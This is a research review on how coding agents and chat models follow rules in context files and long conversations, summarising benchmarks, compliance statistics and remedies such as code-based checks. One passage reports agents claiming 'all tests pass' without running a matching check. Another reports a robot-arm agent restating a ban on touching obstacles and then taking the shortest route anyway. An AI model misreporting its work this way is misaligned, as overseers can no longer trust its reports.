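The current version of the Zurich paper reports a marginal loss in task success for generated context files and a marginal gain for developers' files, and presents neither as established. It no longer supports the stronger conclusion that often circulates. For example, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (a study by Damon McMillan) summarises the Zurich work as showing that context files tend to reduce task success.

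Context files had a clearer effect on the cost of running the agents, which they raised by over 20% on average. The developers' files added 3.3 steps per task and raised the cost by up to 19%.

Success rates stayed flat even though session logs show that the agents didn't ignore the files. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a file present, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code. This extra work accounts for much of the extra cost. When the researchers removed the section on testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench, without a significant change in the share of tasks it solved.

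The agents did what the files asked, but this mostly didn't help them fix the issue. One reason is that the files repeated what the agents could find anyway. Most generated files contained an overview of the repository, but agents with a file took about as many steps to reach the relevant code as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took more, partly because it kept searching for and rereading context files that were already in its context. When the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average. Similarly, adding background knowledge to ordinary prompts produced only small gains when the model already had most of what it needed.

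In a side experiment in the same study, the researchers replaced the original SWE-bench issue descriptions with fuller ones in the style of CTXBench. Without a context file, GPT-5.2 then solved 70.8% of the tasks instead of 57.0%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder solved 46.9% instead of 30.3%. Some of the gain may come from hints, because the model that wrote the new descriptions had seen the accepted fix, although it was told not to give the solution away. Even so, a better description of the task helped far more than a general description of the project.

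### What an equivalence test adds

The Zurich result was not significant, but that doesn't show that the file has no effect. If a study estimates that a file changes the success rate by somewhere between −20 and +25 percentage points, the difference isn't significant, but the file might still be very useful or quite harmful.

An equivalence test is meant for this situation. The researcher chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and asks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. If $\Delta$ is the true difference in success rates and the data give it a confidence interval from $\Delta_{\text{low}}$ to $\Delta_{\text{high}}$, the test succeeds when

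$$-\delta<\Delta_{\text{low}}\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta_{\text{high}}<\delta.$$

This test can support the claim that any effect of a file is smaller than $\delta$, but it can't prove that the file has no effect. The interval from −20 to +25 would fail the test for a margin of 10 points.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran such a test on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The tasks came from accepted changes in three Python repositories. Claude Code was given 15 tasks, and Codex was given the same 15 plus two more. Each agent attempted each task three times under three conditions. In the first, it had no context file. In the always-on condition, its prompt contained the whole AGENTS.md file. In the selective condition, its prompt contained only a hint that it could consult a folder of short articles about the project.

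Claude Code passed the hidden tests in 24 of 45 runs without a file, 25 with the file always on and 25 with the articles. Codex passed in 30 of 51 runs without a file, 29 with the file always on and 27 with the articles. The equivalence analysis put every difference between conditions below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex.

Those bounds are less reliable than they look. In Khatri's simulation, an experiment of this size would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time, and detecting 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The study could still rule out effects of 10 points, probably because the agents either always solved or never solved most of the tasks, whatever the condition. Most of the differences between conditions were therefore exactly zero, which makes the interval narrow, but a different set of 15 tasks could include more where a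 file might change the outcome. Khatri therefore calls the bounds descriptive.

A file had the most room to help on four tasks that Codex had sometimes solved in a trial run. On these tasks, Codex succeeded in 58% of runs without a file and 42% with either kind of context. Four tasks are too few to show that the added context did harm, but the results don't suggest that it helped.

The failed runs are perhaps more informative than the statistics. Khatri looked at attempts that had missed by only a few tests, where one extra fact might have been enough. In one, the agent was asked to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a request had failed. In another, the agent found the relevant rule in the code but connected the check wrongly. Neither agent lacked a fact that a typical context file would contain.

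The selective condition is also flawed. For two of the three repositories, the articles were roughly 10 and 18 times as long as the AGENTS.md file and contained other material, so the comparison changes both the content and how the agent gets it.

The third repository, a compiler called opshin, doesn't have this problem, and it's where the study found its only practical benefit. Its AGENTS.md file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with it always on and 1.7 times in the selective condition. Average running time fell from about 45 minutes to 34 in both conditions with context. This finding needs further testing, because Khatri noticed the pattern only after the main analysis, it rests on four or five tasks, and Codex didn't save time in the same way.

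Studies disagree about whether instruction files make agents more efficient. Lulla and colleagues, as cited by Voria and colleagues, found that having an AGENTS.md file in a repository was associated with 28.6% less running time, while the Zurich team found higher costs. The results may differ because the files contain different instructions. An instruction to run the tests adds work, while a warning to avoid a slow test suite removes some, so there is no reason to expect every file to have the same effect.

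### One comment in every function

A test of whether agents follow a particular line in a context file needs a rule they would never follow by accident. McMillan's rule required every new or modified function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. A program checked for the comment. In 50 sessions without a context file, none of 524 functions had it.

McMillan then varied four features of the configuration, mainly with Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code on a small web project. The five coding tasks ranged from a one-function page to a full analytics dashboard, and each ran ten times in every condition.

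| Feature | What changed | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | top, a quarter down, centre, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, with AGENTS.md and two more in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradiction | absent or present in AGENTS.md | 63.7%, 64.1% |

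None of these differences was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. For file size and contradictions, McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results favoured no effect over an effect by about 10 to 1 for size and 19 to 1 for contradictions. These ratios depend on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis assumes, but they stayed above 4 to 1 under every assumption McMillan tried. The evidence is weaker for position and number of files, where McMillan can rule out differences of more than about six points but not smaller ones.

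The result for size does not necessarily conflict with the finding that compliance falls as a prompt accumulates rules, because the experiments scored different things. McMillan scored one very simple rule, and the surrounding lines neither reduced the space for it in the output nor made it harder to carry out. A 500-line file is also short compared with the inputs that caused problems in padding tests.

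More surprisingly, contradicting the first file made no measurable difference. The second file told the agent not to put any comments inside function bodies except documentation, which forbade what the first file required. The agent may favor a specific rule with a stated reason over a general preference for clean code, or it may give CLAUDE.md priority. McMillan didn't test either explanation and warns that a contradiction with closer wording might do more damage. It is still worth fixing files that disagree, since the agent can't satisfy both.

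All the figures in the table are low. The agent skipped the rule in roughly a third of functions, although following it takes only a few characters. Model and project mattered more than any of the four features. Sonnet 4.6 reached 67.7% compliance and Opus 4.6 reached 54.9% in the same condition, and Sonnet fell to 56.7% on a larger project. The task mattered even more, with compliance averaging 71% when the agent built the dashboard and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar, although both tasks involved about the same number of functions.

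McMillan also noticed that compliance fell as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that started at 80% compliance (odds of 4 to 1) would fall to about 69% (2.2 to 1) after ten more functions.

The decline was uneven, however. About two thirds of the sessions with a file contained at least one omission, and in half of those the first came by the fourth function. After the first omission, the agent still complied in 55% of cases. Compliance fell steeply in the dashboard task but showed no overall trend in a task that added a login system. McMillan found the decline in the data rather than setting out to test for it, although the same downward slope appeared with Opus 4.6 and on the second project.

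McMillan kept the wording of the rule fixed, but wording matters a lot for some models. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested four ways of writing a similar rule, which required a specific comment in every Python function that the agent added or changed. A session counted as compliant only if all of those functions had the comment.

| Style of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
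|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| Explanatory | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Conditional | 64.2% | 35.6% |
| Prohibitive | 70.7% | 17.3% |

For Sonnet 5, rewording the rule changed compliance by 54 points, several times the largest difference between McMillan's file layouts. The 17.3% suggests that a developer who wants a comment in every function should ask for it directly. It doesn't show that Sonnet 5 ignores prohibitions in general, because the agent still had to add something to comply.

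### Structural rules for a whole server

Many project rules make a programming task harder, although a comment adds almost no difficulty. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked agents to write the server side of a blogging application from scratch. They varied the number of rules about how to build it, but kept the same 19 required operations and the same 291 checks of its behaviour. The rules were in the prompt, not in a context file, but they resemble the architectural rules that developers put in such files.

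Every prompt named a web framework, and some added one, two or three further requirements: a layered arrangement of the code, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it. The table gives the average share of checks passed for four combinations of agent software and model.

| Agent and model | Framework only | One more rule | Two more | Three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
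| Mini-SWE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent with Kimi-K2.5 | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent with GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |

Across the eight combinations that passed more than half of the checks at the start, the average fell by 30 points. GPT-5.2 recovered some of its loss when the third rule was added, and Dente and colleagues suggest that naming the library told it more clearly how to handle the data. (That model had only 12 runs at each level, so chance may have played a part.)

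Despite its name, "constraint decay" mostly did not come from agents increasingly breaking the rules. A separate program checked whether each server had the required structure, and a run that broke a structural rule scored zero. Without that penalty, the average drop would still have been 28 points, instead of 30. Of the failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next that the researchers classified, 1% were outright violations and 71% were logic errors, where the server started but behaved incorrectly.

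So the agents generally used the database they were told to use and then made mistakes with it. Requiring PostgreSQL, a full database system, lowered scores by 19 points on average, and requiring the simpler SQLite lowered them by 14. The layered structure lowered scores by 9 points, and the access libraries by between 0.6 and 1.5. Without such rules, an agent can store data in whatever way it handles best. The rules therefore changed the task as well as adding to the list of instructions, much as a compulsory licence notice may have made a line-length limit harder to keep.

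Two lines of equal length in a context file can therefore affect an agent's performance very differently. In McMillan's experiment, a rule about comments had no detectable effect on the share of tests that the agent's code passed. A line requiring a certain database may lower that share considerably, but the project may need the line anyway.

### What passing tests leave out

A developer could fairly object that success rates don't measure what these files are for. A rule like "do not add a package without asking" exists because someone has to maintain the packages, not to make more tests pass. A solution that adds three packages without asking can still get a full score on a benchmark.

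The objection is right that the Zurich and Khatri experiments provide little evidence about whether context files keep a project consistent. The Zurich team also recommends using the files for unusual practices that an agent couldn't work out from the code. But the objection doesn't show that the files do keep a project consistent. Finding that out would require checking the rules themselves.

Voria and colleagues checked whether agents followed the context files in real projects. They collected 621 versions of these files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made while the files were in force. One model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a small program to check each instruction that left evidence in the code. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never.

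Some of that split arises because many instructions applied to very few commits. About a quarter applied to only one, so they could score only 0% or 100%, and half applied to three or fewer. The checking programs also tended to report compliance whenever they found no violation, although the researchers reduced this problem by testing each instruction only on commits that touched relevant files.

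There is also no comparison with commits made without a context file, so an agent that names its functions the way the file asks may only be copying the code around it. McMillan's comment rule avoids this uncertainty, but hardly any project has such a rule.

Rules about process are harder to check in finished code. "Run the linter" is a clear instruction, but unless the linter (a program that flags errors and poor style) finds something to fix, the changed files look the same whether or not the agent ran it. Of 767 clear instructions about building and running software in Voria's data, only 189 could be checked from the code. Session logs are better evidence because they record the commands, and the Zurich team used them to show that agents do use the tools a file names. The agent's own report is worse evidence. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a study in which some agents wrote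 "all tests pass" without having run a matching check.

Important rules can be enforced by code, so that they don't depend on the model remembering them. *ContextCov* (2026) turns the rules in a context file into programs that check the agent's work and run without a model. For some architectural rules that are too vague to check this way, it writes a checklist for a reviewer. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compliance reached 88.3% with these checks, compared with 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. In the shop's project, a few lines of code could reject any change to `src/generated`, and any attempt to add a banned new package could trigger a request for the developer's approval.

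Facts about the code need to be kept up to date, because an agent may act on them after they stop being true. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices, unless the file included a one-sentence fix that the researchers had devised. If the shop's developer changes the database to store prices in euros and forgets to update his context file, the agent may well keep dividing prices by 100.

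## Rules stated early in a long conversation

A context file usually stays the same while an agent works, but a conversation gets longer with every message, and the model writes half of those messages. Suppose the shop owner starts a chat by telling the model to write each description as one paragraph of at most 80 words. She works through her catalogue, one product per message.

### Tokens, turns and active rules

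The first five descriptions follow the rule. In her sixth message she asks how two lunchboxes differ, and the model reasonably replies with a bulleted list. The next description, for a backpack, has a one-sentence introduction and four bullets. She rewrites it as a paragraph herself without telling the model. By the twentieth message, nearly every description has bullets.

In this made-up example, the rule could still be in the context. The whole chat might come to 3,000 tokens, short enough to include her first message. If she asked the model what format she had asked for, it would probably quote the rule correctly.

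The numbers of tokens and turns both grew during this chat (a turn is one message from the user and the model's reply). If she had also asked for the warranty in message eight, the number of active rules would have grown too. Because these usually grow together, a fall in compliance over a conversation doesn't show which of them caused it. Each turn also adds a reply that either follows the rule or breaks it, and this matters a great deal.

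### The same requirements in one message or several

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user reveals the requirements gradually. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, for tasks such as writing Python functions, querying databases and solving school maths problems, and split each one into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. The user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages.

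GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instructions per message. As a control, the researchers joined the pieces into a bulleted list and sent it as a single message. If cutting up the instructions had removed information or made them confusing, models would have done worse on the joined version too.

Across 15 models, the joined version scored 95.1% as high as the original instruction, while the piecemeal version scored 39% lower than the original on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97.4% of the coding tasks from the original instructions, 95.7% from the joined pieces and 68.1% from pieces spread over a conversation. The piecemeal scores were lower even though the model often had several tries, since the conversation ended as soon as any attempt was correct.

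Laban and Hayashi's main explanation is that models answer too early. A model given only part of the problem fills in the rest with assumptions and proposes a full solution. When the missing facts arrive, it tends to revise that solution instead of starting again, and the answers get longer. The models also relied too much on the first and last messages and too little on the ones in between. The performance of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, dropped about as much as the others'. Their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

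The number of turns mattered little. When the researchers split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini already had trouble with two. In a translation task where each message added two more sentences of a document, neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once. A new sentence doesn't change the translation of the previous ones, so starting before the whole document arrives does no harm.

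The paper attributes most of the loss to unreliability, which is less convincing. For each instruction, the researchers ran ten conversations and calculated

$$A=P_{90}(S),\qquad U=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S),$$

where $S$ is the set of ten scores and $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are its 90th and 10th percentiles. They call $A$ aptitude and $U$ unreliability. From the original instructions to the piecemeal ones, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%.

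However, four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail. With ten runs of such a task, and percentiles calculated in the usual way, a model that succeeds twice gets the top score for aptitude and the worst possible score for unreliability, and so does a model that succeeds eight times. A model could therefore become much less likely to solve a problem without any loss of measured aptitude. The fall in average performance doesn't depend on how aptitude and unreliability are defined.

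### Complete context at the start

If models do badly because they start answering before they have all the information, it might help for the user to repeat what she has already said. Laban and Hayashi tested two ways of doing this on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the requirements | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces joined in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
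| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, each time with all the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all of them in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains everything in the joined version, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. The two inputs differ only in the conversation before that message, which includes the model's own premature attempts. So repeating the requirements helps, but the old attempts still lower the score while they remain in the context.

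This supports the paper's advice to consolidate the requirements and start a new conversation with them, much like copying out the evidence from a long input. It's also a good reason to put any known requirements in the first message, as in the selective prompt for the water bottle.

But the experiment compared two ways of delivering the same information, so it doesn't show that a first message should contain more than the task needs. An exhaustive list of requirements also has its own drawbacks. And people discover some requirements only by reading a draft. In those cases they need a first attempt, though they don't have to build on it.

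The simulated users were also unusually cooperative, since they always supplied everything the model needed by the end. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations probably go worse. They didn't test creative writing, where a wrong first draft may matter less, and the newest models they tested date from early 2025.

### Rules that accumulate

In the shop owner's chat, the paragraph rule applied to a new description each time, so no answer depended on information from several messages. Kutomanov reviews two benchmarks from 2024 that were early attempts to measure how well models follow standing rules like this one.

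Multi-IF extends IFEval to three turns. Each turn adds a rule, and the earlier rules still apply. All 14 models tested did worse with each turn, and OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 0.877 on the first to 0.707 on the third. The models also increasingly broke rules they had followed earlier in the conversation. Part of the decline would presumably also occur if all the rules were given in a single message, because the last turn has more rules to follow than the first.

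MMMT-IF tests models in conversations of up to 20 turns about images. Between questions, it adds rules about the form of the answer, such as which letter a sentence must start with, and up to six apply at once. Averaged over three models, per-rule compliance fell from 0.81 at the first turn to 0.64 at the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 points.

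Repeating the six rules doesn't make them easier to satisfy together, so the gain suggests that part of the difficulty was finding them. The repetition gathered the rules, which had been scattered over the conversation, and placed them next to the point where the model started writing. Either change could have helped, so the gain doesn't show what made the rules hard to find.

### Fifty turns with the same questions

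*SEQUOR* does more to separate the effect of the number of turns from the effect of the number of rules. Its rules come from real users' messages, such as a request to write as if talking to a child. The researchers dropped rules that models tend to follow without being asked. They then created 200 simulated users with 50 questions each and ran the same questions under different arrangements of rules. The score is the share of responses that follow every rule in force.

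| Arrangement of constraints | Average drop from turn 1 to turn 50, 11 models | Drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, all given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| A random mix of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite performed best of the models, most of which have open weights. The abstract's figure of 11% for a single constraint is close to Gemini's result and well below the average.

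The 63% partly reflects the number of constraints, because a conversation gets harder as it goes from one constraint to three. A fairer comparison starts once the third constraint has been added. From then on, both kinds of three-constraint conversation have the same questions and the same number of constraints, but the models did worse when the constraints had been added one at a time.

This result is odd because the added constraints are more recent than the ones given at the start. The researchers suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new ones. The model's earlier replies may also act as bad examples. If the third constraint is added at turn 21, the model has already written 20 replies without it, and most of them probably break it, since models rarely satisfy these constraints without being asked.

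The replacement test supports the same conclusion. In some conversations, the user replaced the constraint with a new one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level at each replacement, even at turn 41. So a long conversation doesn't by itself stop a model from following a rule in the latest message. However, accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had after the first turn. After a replacement, the history also contained replies that followed a different rule.

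The drops for constraints given at the start may be somewhat overstated. When a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the software removed the oldest messages, so some models may have lost the rule altogether. Lost messages can't explain the 27% drop in the random mix, where every active constraint appeared within the previous 15 turns. The judge's errors, described earlier, remain a problem for all these figures.

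### Earlier replies as examples

In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested how much earlier replies matter by assembling conversations from existing questions and answers. The first message stated a rule, such as starting each response with "Indeed", and the model wrote only the last reply. The researchers left the earlier replies unchanged, edited all of them to follow the rule, or edited all of them to break it. Their benchmark, VerIFY, has 28 rules that a program can check.

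The table gives results for Llama 3 70B at 50 turns. It covers only the style rules and leaves out rules like "never use the letter z", which a reply can easily satisfy by accident.

| Earlier replies | Rule never stated | Rule in the first message | Rule in every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 57.7% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| Left as they were | 3.1% | 27.7% | 33.9% |
| Break the rule | 1.5% | 21.5% | 30.0% |

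With unedited replies, stating the rule in every message instead of once raised compliance by 6 points. Editing the earlier replies to follow the rule raised it by 61 points. Compliant replies without a stated rule worked about twice as well as a rule stated once among unedited replies. Models can pick up a pattern from examples in their context, which researchers call in-context learning. Here, when the pattern conflicted with the instruction, the models usually followed the pattern.

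These conversations were also short, averaging fewer than 5,000 tokens even at 50 turns, compared with 30,000 tokens of padding in some earlier tests. Attention dilution may play a part, but it's hard to see how it could produce a gap of 61 points between conversations of nearly the same length.

The effect varied between models. For Gemma 2 27B, compliance with style rules at 50 turns was 59% when the earlier replies had followed the rule and 35% when they had broken it. All four models in the experiment are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and real conversations rarely contain 49 bad replies in a row. Still, the result fits what happened in the shop owner's chat. The bulleted comparison was harmless in itself, but she left it and the bulleted backpack description in the history, where the model could imitate them.

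### Six ways to recover

Robinette and colleagues then tested remedies for replies that broke the rule. They took a conversation in which every reply followed the rule and inserted one that broke it five turns before the end. The model wrote the remaining replies. Whenever one broke the rule, the researchers applied a remedy, and they scored the last reply.

Five of the remedies change only the text of the conversation. The simplest is to repeat the rule in the next message, which adds about 30 tokens. The second is to explain what was wrong and then repeat the rule, and the third is to replace the bad reply in the history with a corrected one. The fourth is to put the explanation, the corrected reply and the rule together in the next message. The fifth is to have a model summarise the conversation so far, then replace the old messages with the summary and the rule.

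The sixth, instruction-guided attention, changes the model's calculations. It computes attention over the rule separately from attention over the rest of the context and then mixes the two outputs:

$$a=\alpha\,a_{\text{rule}}+(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{context}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.6$, the rule's share stays at 60% however long the conversation gets. $\alpha$ can't go much higher, because Gemma 7B produced gibberish at 0.8.

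The table shows average compliance over conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns, for all 28 rules.

| Remedy | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 46.4% | 61.7% | 80.0% |
| Repeat the rule | 63.3% | 77.6% | 65.4% | 84.3% |
| Explain the mistake and repeat the rule | 63.1% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 86.3% |
| Replace the bad reply | 63.6% | 52.4% | 61.2% | 80.4% |
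| Explain, correct and repeat | 53.7% | 73.5% | 61.8% | 84.8% |
| Summarise and repeat the rule | 61.0% | 79.4% | 60.0% | 78.8% |
| Instruction-guided attention | 41.0% | 83.1% | not reported | not reported |

The improvement of "up to 79%" in the paper's abstract matches the result for Gemma 2 27B with instruction-guided attention, where compliance rose from 46.4% to 83.1%. That is a gain of 37 percentage points, or 79% of the starting value. On Gemma 7B, the same method lowered compliance by 16 points, mainly because the model declined to answer.

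Gemma 2 27B also had an unusually low starting point. At 25 turns, it complied 33.6% of the time after a single bad reply, but 47.5% of the time in the earlier test, where every previous reply was bad. I can't explain this. Replacing the bad reply should have restored the fully compliant history that gave 68.2% in the earlier test, but the model then complied only 40.7% of the time. Its large gains may therefore depend on some detail of the setup.

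For the other three models, the best remedy added between 4 and 7 points. Repeating the rule helped all four models, and any user can do it. The shop owner could have written "one paragraph, no bullets" in the message after the backpack, but she would have had to notice the mistake first. In the experiment, the researchers' software detected the mistakes.

### The model's own long answer

A long reply can also put distance between a rule and the text the model is writing, because the model's output becomes part of its context. If the shop owner asks for all 100 descriptions in one reply, 99 of them will come between her instructions and the last description.

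LongGenBench, which Kutomanov also reviews, set requirements for particular parts of answers 16,000 or 32,000 tokens long. Models began to deviate noticeably from the requirements after about 4,000 tokens, and deviated more as the answers went on. Qwen2-72B satisfied only 24% of the requirements at 16,000 tokens. Around 45% of the long answers degenerated into repetition.

Models miss some requirements simply because they stop writing before they reach the sections those requirements apply to. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models for documents of up to 500 chapters and ran each request five times. When they asked for a story in 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote seven sections on average and 959 words, about 5% of the target length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sections and 176 words.

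Claude's five stories were almost the same length, with a standard deviation of about three words, so it would score highly on consistency alone. He et al. therefore measure both how much the lengths vary and how close their average is to the target. Some of their prompts also set rules for individual sections, such as a keyword, a theme or the first letter, so that they can distinguish a section that breaks its rule from one the model never wrote.

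Their remedy, GLoBo, changes how the model chooses its next token and suppresses tokens linked to known failures, such as ending too early. It raised the average length of the base model's output by 148% and cut the variation by 69%. Ordinary users can't do this with a commercial chat product. The shop owner could instead ask for ten descriptions at a time and start a new conversation with her rules for each batch, which keeps both the answers and the history short.

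The models in these two tests are from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may write much longer answers, but each sentence would still add to the distance between the rule and the text the model is writing.

### Checking the rule outside the conversation

Repeating a rule makes the model more likely to follow it but doesn't guarantee that it will. If breaking the rule would do real damage, code can enforce it, as it can for rules in a context file. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to robot arms controlled by coding agents in *SAFEHARNESS*.

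In each task, the arm had to move an object, and the prompt forbade touching an obstacle such as a wine bottle or a mug. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, left the obstacle undisturbed in only about 34% of runs. An obstacle counted as disturbed if it moved by more than a millimetre.

Xu and colleagues then added software around the agent. An image model draws a box around the obstacle, and the agent proposes a route for the arm as a series of points. A separate program checks whether the arm, or anything it is holding, would enter the box. If so, the program rejects the route and the agent must plan another. When gripping or releasing the object, the agent also has to choose a direction that keeps the gripper clear of the obstacle. With these additions, the arm avoided the obstacle in 91.9% of runs, and the share of completed tasks rose from 50% to 81.2%.

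A run can take hundreds of steps, each of which adds text or an image to the conversation, while the rule stays near the beginning. The design helps in these long sessions because the checking program keeps the obstacle's position outside the conversation, so the check works the same way at step 300 as at step 3. The software also limits how often the agent can look at the route image again, because repeated images lengthen the context without adding information.

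However, the results don't show that the growing conversation caused the collisions. Xu and colleagues mainly blame the agent's planning, because the agent restated the rule in its reasoning and then took the shortest route anyway. The added software also helped the agent find safe routes, so the check doesn't account for all of the improvement.

The shop owner's rule is much easier to check than a robot's route. A short script can count the words and paragraphs in every description, from the first of the day to the fiftieth, and send back any that break the rule.

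## Prohibitions and required actions in the same long session

Suppose the shop owner had started her chat with two rules: include the product's stock number in every description, and never use bullet points. By the twentieth product, every description still has its stock number, but most also have bullets. A script that checks only for stock numbers would pass all twenty descriptions.

The first rule is a required action and the second is a prohibition. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that models generally show this pattern, following prohibitions less reliably as a session gets longer while still carrying out required actions. The data support a narrower claim than the one in the title.

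### Eight rules in one debugging session

Gamage asked 12 models to investigate an invented fault in which a web application had lost the connection to its cache. The models could ask to read files, run commands and search logs, and a program answered these requests with prepared results. In the second turn, the user told the model to read a policy file containing eight rules. Three required the model to begin every response with "STATUS:", include the incident number INC-08453, and end with "[AUDIT-OK]". The other five banned bullet points, Markdown headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

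After a few specific questions, the user kept sending the same message asking the model to continue investigating. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked that report against all eight rules. Each depth had its own sessions, usually 30 per model and condition. The longest sessions reached about 35,000 tokens, well within the models' context windows, so the policy file always stayed in context.

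Gamage tested three conditions. The first added nothing to the session. The second added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third, used with only two models, replaced these with 20 descriptions of monitoring probes, meant as neutral padding of similar length. Gamage's count of 4,416 sessions apparently leaves out the 360 with padding.

### One ban accounts for most of the decline

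With nothing added, Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Gamage recorded compliance with each rule separately for four models. The table shows how compliance changed from turn 5 to turn 25 for three of them, again with nothing added.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
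| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with "[AUDIT-OK]" | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No Markdown headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
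| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

The fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, showed almost no decline. It broke no rule in 178 sessions with nothing added and used bullets in two of 185 sessions with the cloud tools. Gamage doesn't know why, but Gemma's results show that the scoring program alone doesn't cause the decline.

The fall from 73% to 33% is for one prohibition, although the abstract presents it as a fall in compliance with prohibitions in general. Averaged over all five prohibitions, Mistral's compliance fell from 95% to 80% over the same turns. The models did not always perform the required actions either. Qwen left out the closing marker in more than half of its reports at every depth, and Nemotron got better at all three required actions as the sessions went on. Gamage suggests that the closing marker is a special case because it leaves no visible trace in the output,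 which is puzzling, since "[AUDIT-OK]" is as visible as "STATUS:".

The abstract's p-value (below $10^{-33}$) comes from a test of whether Mistral broke prohibitions more often than it skipped required actions, with all depths combined. A separate test of whether that gap widened over the session gave p = 0.04.

Still, a team monitoring a long session would have to look at the score for each ban. At turn 16, all of Mistral's reports included the incident number, but two thirds broke the bullet ban, so a team that checked only for the number would have missed the problem. Averaging all eight rules wouldn't help much, because the average fell only from 97% to 87%.

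Asking a model whether it remembers the rules is not a reliable way to check that it is following them. Kruthof (2026) tested seven models in sessions where a user repeatedly refined a research idea, and found that the models could accurately restate constraints they were breaking.

### Tokens, tool descriptions or turns

Gamage blames attention dilution. The paper offers two kinds of evidence about length, and they fit together badly.

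In a regression covering 4,004 sessions, the number of tokens predicted failure, while the number of turns had no detectable effect of its own (p = 0.78). But length alone doesn't explain the failures, because neutral padding did less harm than the tool descriptions despite being about 2,800 tokens longer. Averaged over the six depths, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke at least one rule in 46% of sessions with the cloud tool descriptions and 33% with nothing added. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were 27% and 19%. The padding reproduced 38% of Gemini's increase and none of Llama's. Gamage concludes that the content of the descriptions caused 62% to 100% of the effect.

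The regression may not have separated the effect of token count from that of the tool descriptions, because sessions with the descriptions were also longer. The 62% and 100% are also uncertain because they are shares of small differences. With roughly 180 sessions per condition, Llama's 7-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points.

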